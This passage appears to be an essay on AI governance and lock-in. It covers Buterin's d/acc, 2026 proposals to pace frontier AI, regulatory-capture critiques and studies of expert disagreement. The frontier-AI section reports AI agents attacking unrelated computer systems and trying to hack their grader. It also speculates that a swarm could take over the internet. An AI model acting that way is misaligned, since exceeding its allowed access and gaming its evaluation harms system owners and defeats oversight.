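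Caplan thought totalitarian states fell partly because new leaders lost faith in the system. An institution run by AI would not need new leaders. It could keep exact copies of a digital mind in many places and ask the mind to judge each new situation. To avoid value drift, it could start a fresh copy of the original for every important decision, or brief several copies differently and let them discuss the answer.

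If drift were random, the institution could also let many AIs vote. With 11 AIs, each with an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority has drifted is only about 3 in 10,000. Voting doesn't help if the same experience changes all the AIs in the same way. A very conservative institution could shield them from such experiences, in the extreme case by ending progress in philosophy.

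The institution would also have to survive its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival or leaving to settle space. They expected it to last until it met aliens or ran out of resources. They thought a large majority of the world's powers could create such an institution by agreeing to set it up and let it defend itself.

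A world of many powers could become permanent too. If independent groups set off into space in different directions, global coordination might become impossible forever, which *AGI and Lock-in* counts as a form of lock-in. Values might also stabilize without anyone planning it, if technology stopped changing, people stopped dying, and AIs could pursue every goal equally well. Competition would then have little tendency to favor some values over others, whereas in Hanson's forecasts it does favor some. People who want to keep humanity's options open therefore have reason to fear irreversible dispersal as well as irreversible central control. They may also want some stability, since liberal democracy might not survive without it.

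### Defense without a center

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has tried to avoid choosing between a dangerous free-for-all and a powerful central authority. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that favor defense and can work without central control, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure computers, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact without revealing anything else. He called the program d/acc; the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. Strong defense was also one of Assadi's three ways out of a future that nobody chose. This approach would help with Bostrom's black balls only if somebody could find a defense and enough people adopted it in time.

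In January 2025 Buterin considered what to do if AI moved too fast for this. He favored making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that was not enough, he suggested building a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial-scale AI hardware would stop working unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies.

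The same signatures would authorize every machine, so the bodies could not shut down one country's computers without shutting down everyone else's. A government that tried to exploit the shutdown would lose its own AI too, unless it had hidden some machines that did not need the signatures.

### The proposals to pace frontier AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The employees said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

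In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He thought a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

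The incident is relevant to Hanson's hope that law could protect people among competing AIs. Grace's version of that argument assumed each AI would fear that the others would rob it next. According to Amodei, the agents in the swarm sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They all came from one company, so the incident is weaker evidence about how AIs from rival developers would treat one another.

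On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
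- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve later models, and an agency could make the wait longer.
- An agency could stop models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period would slow the feedback that Yudkowsky described in 2008. If every new generation had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most about four to six generations a year. Hanson had expected ordinary economic friction to prevent a foom without any such law. A secret project would not comply with the waiting period, so the rule depends on the evaluators detecting such projects.

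Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, predicted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the legal wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He predicted that Anthropic's own 14-day trial wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much harsher. He compared the plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wanted to stop the car instead.

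Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely. Much of this disagreement is about time. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Someone could switch positions by changing those estimates, without feeling any differently about central power.

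Amodei's plan would limit what companies can do without putting everything under one authority. Congress would write the law, an agency would enforce it, and outside evaluators would supply evidence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm. Several companies would keep competing. He wants to coordinate with China on safety but keep the export controls, so he would disperse power within democratic countries while trying to preserve their lead over authoritarian ones.

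The agency could still become dangerous. Parekh observes that its power to block training would come close to a licensing requirement. A president who controlled the agency could stop every project except a favored one, which would then have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that officials can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but he would still give the government the power to block training. He sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap that applied equally to all would leave officials less room to choose a winner, and Buterin's signatures have the same advantage.

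On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman valued competition partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power. Their plan creates no powerful enforcer, but each company would have to trust its rivals.

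Altman and Brockman also warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence that people could safely leave in charge, but Altman and Brockman would rather never build one than give up human control of the future. Better alignment would therefore not fully answer their objection, which is partly about what sort of future is worth having.

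### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

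Fixed costs do favor large companies. If complying with a law costs $50 million a year, that is half a percent of a $10 billion budget but half of a $100 million budget. The objection applies less to small custom models than to a new company trying to reach the frontier, because Amodei's requirements are for frontier models and the companies that build them. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. If Congress included those in the law, Sacks would have a much stronger case.

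According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, Sacks replied to Amodei's first essay by telling the leading companies to go ahead and stop pretending they needed permission. This does not address the problem that a company that slows down alone loses ground. OpenAI said its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Other critics share Sacks's suspicion but not all of his politics. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026), a column in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, argues that big business did not need to capture the regulations because it had created them. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), in the left-leaning *New Republic*, calls it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but argues against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible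 Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, favors light rules that would not sacrifice innovation.

A dislike of concentrated power does not by itself determine which of these policies someone will support. People who share that dislike may want a strong agency to restrain companies or may prefer to leave companies alone, depending on whether they fear companies or agencies more. This complicates the idea of a single political temperament.

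So far AI companies have mostly regulated themselves. In September Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Later that month the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Congress had passed no new AI law by 2 December. Democrats will control both houses from January, but the president can veto what they pass.

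### What studies of disagreement have found

The people in these disputes usually justify their positions with forecasts. Two research projects have tried to find out why forecasts about AI differ so much.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that found large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters about threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI, all specialists, and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The institute's paper *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

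The participants worked together to find questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the danger. Neither group moved far toward the other. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about 1 percentage point. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025, *Risk Analysis*) later presented the project as a test of the limits of such collaborations.

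The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The median skeptic saw a 30 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, against 40 percent for the median concerned participant. This question also counted major falls in population and very low well-being, so the answers are not directly comparable with the estimates for 2100. Still, many skeptics evidently did not think AI was harmless. Hanson similarly gives a sudden takeover very little chance but expects humans to be marginal eventually.

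Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reported that the groups differed mainly in their expectations about the long-term future and in who they thought bore the burden of proof, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about. The study did not distinguish general caution about unprecedented claims from dislike of one conclusion.

Better near-term predictions may not settle the dispute. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7 percent to benchmark results that occurred. This should lower confidence in their forecasts of AI abilities, but it does not show how governments, companies or AIs will behave once AI is more capable.

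Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried.

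Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, worried people may be more likely to read about it, or an earlier outlook may lead people to both the knowledge and the fear. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations, and familiarity with an argument doesn't show that it is right. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) records how widely the estimates of even well-known experts differ, from a confident zero for Yann LeCun to almost 100 percent for Yudkowsky.

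Field also found that experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. If AI is a tool, its owners are the main danger, and sharing it widely prevents any of them from ruling the rest. If nobody can control it, each additional owner adds another chance of disaster. Two people with the same dislike of central power could therefore give opposite advice about who should have AI because they disagree about alignment.

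Both projects asked about the danger from AI, but a study of the singleton dispute would also have to ask people what they want. Researchers could first record each person's forecasts and general attitude to central authority. They could then ask a random half of the participants to suppose that one AI project will inevitably take over, and the other half to suppose that none can. The second group's answers would be more informative about temperament, because only that group could choose whether to have a world authority at all.
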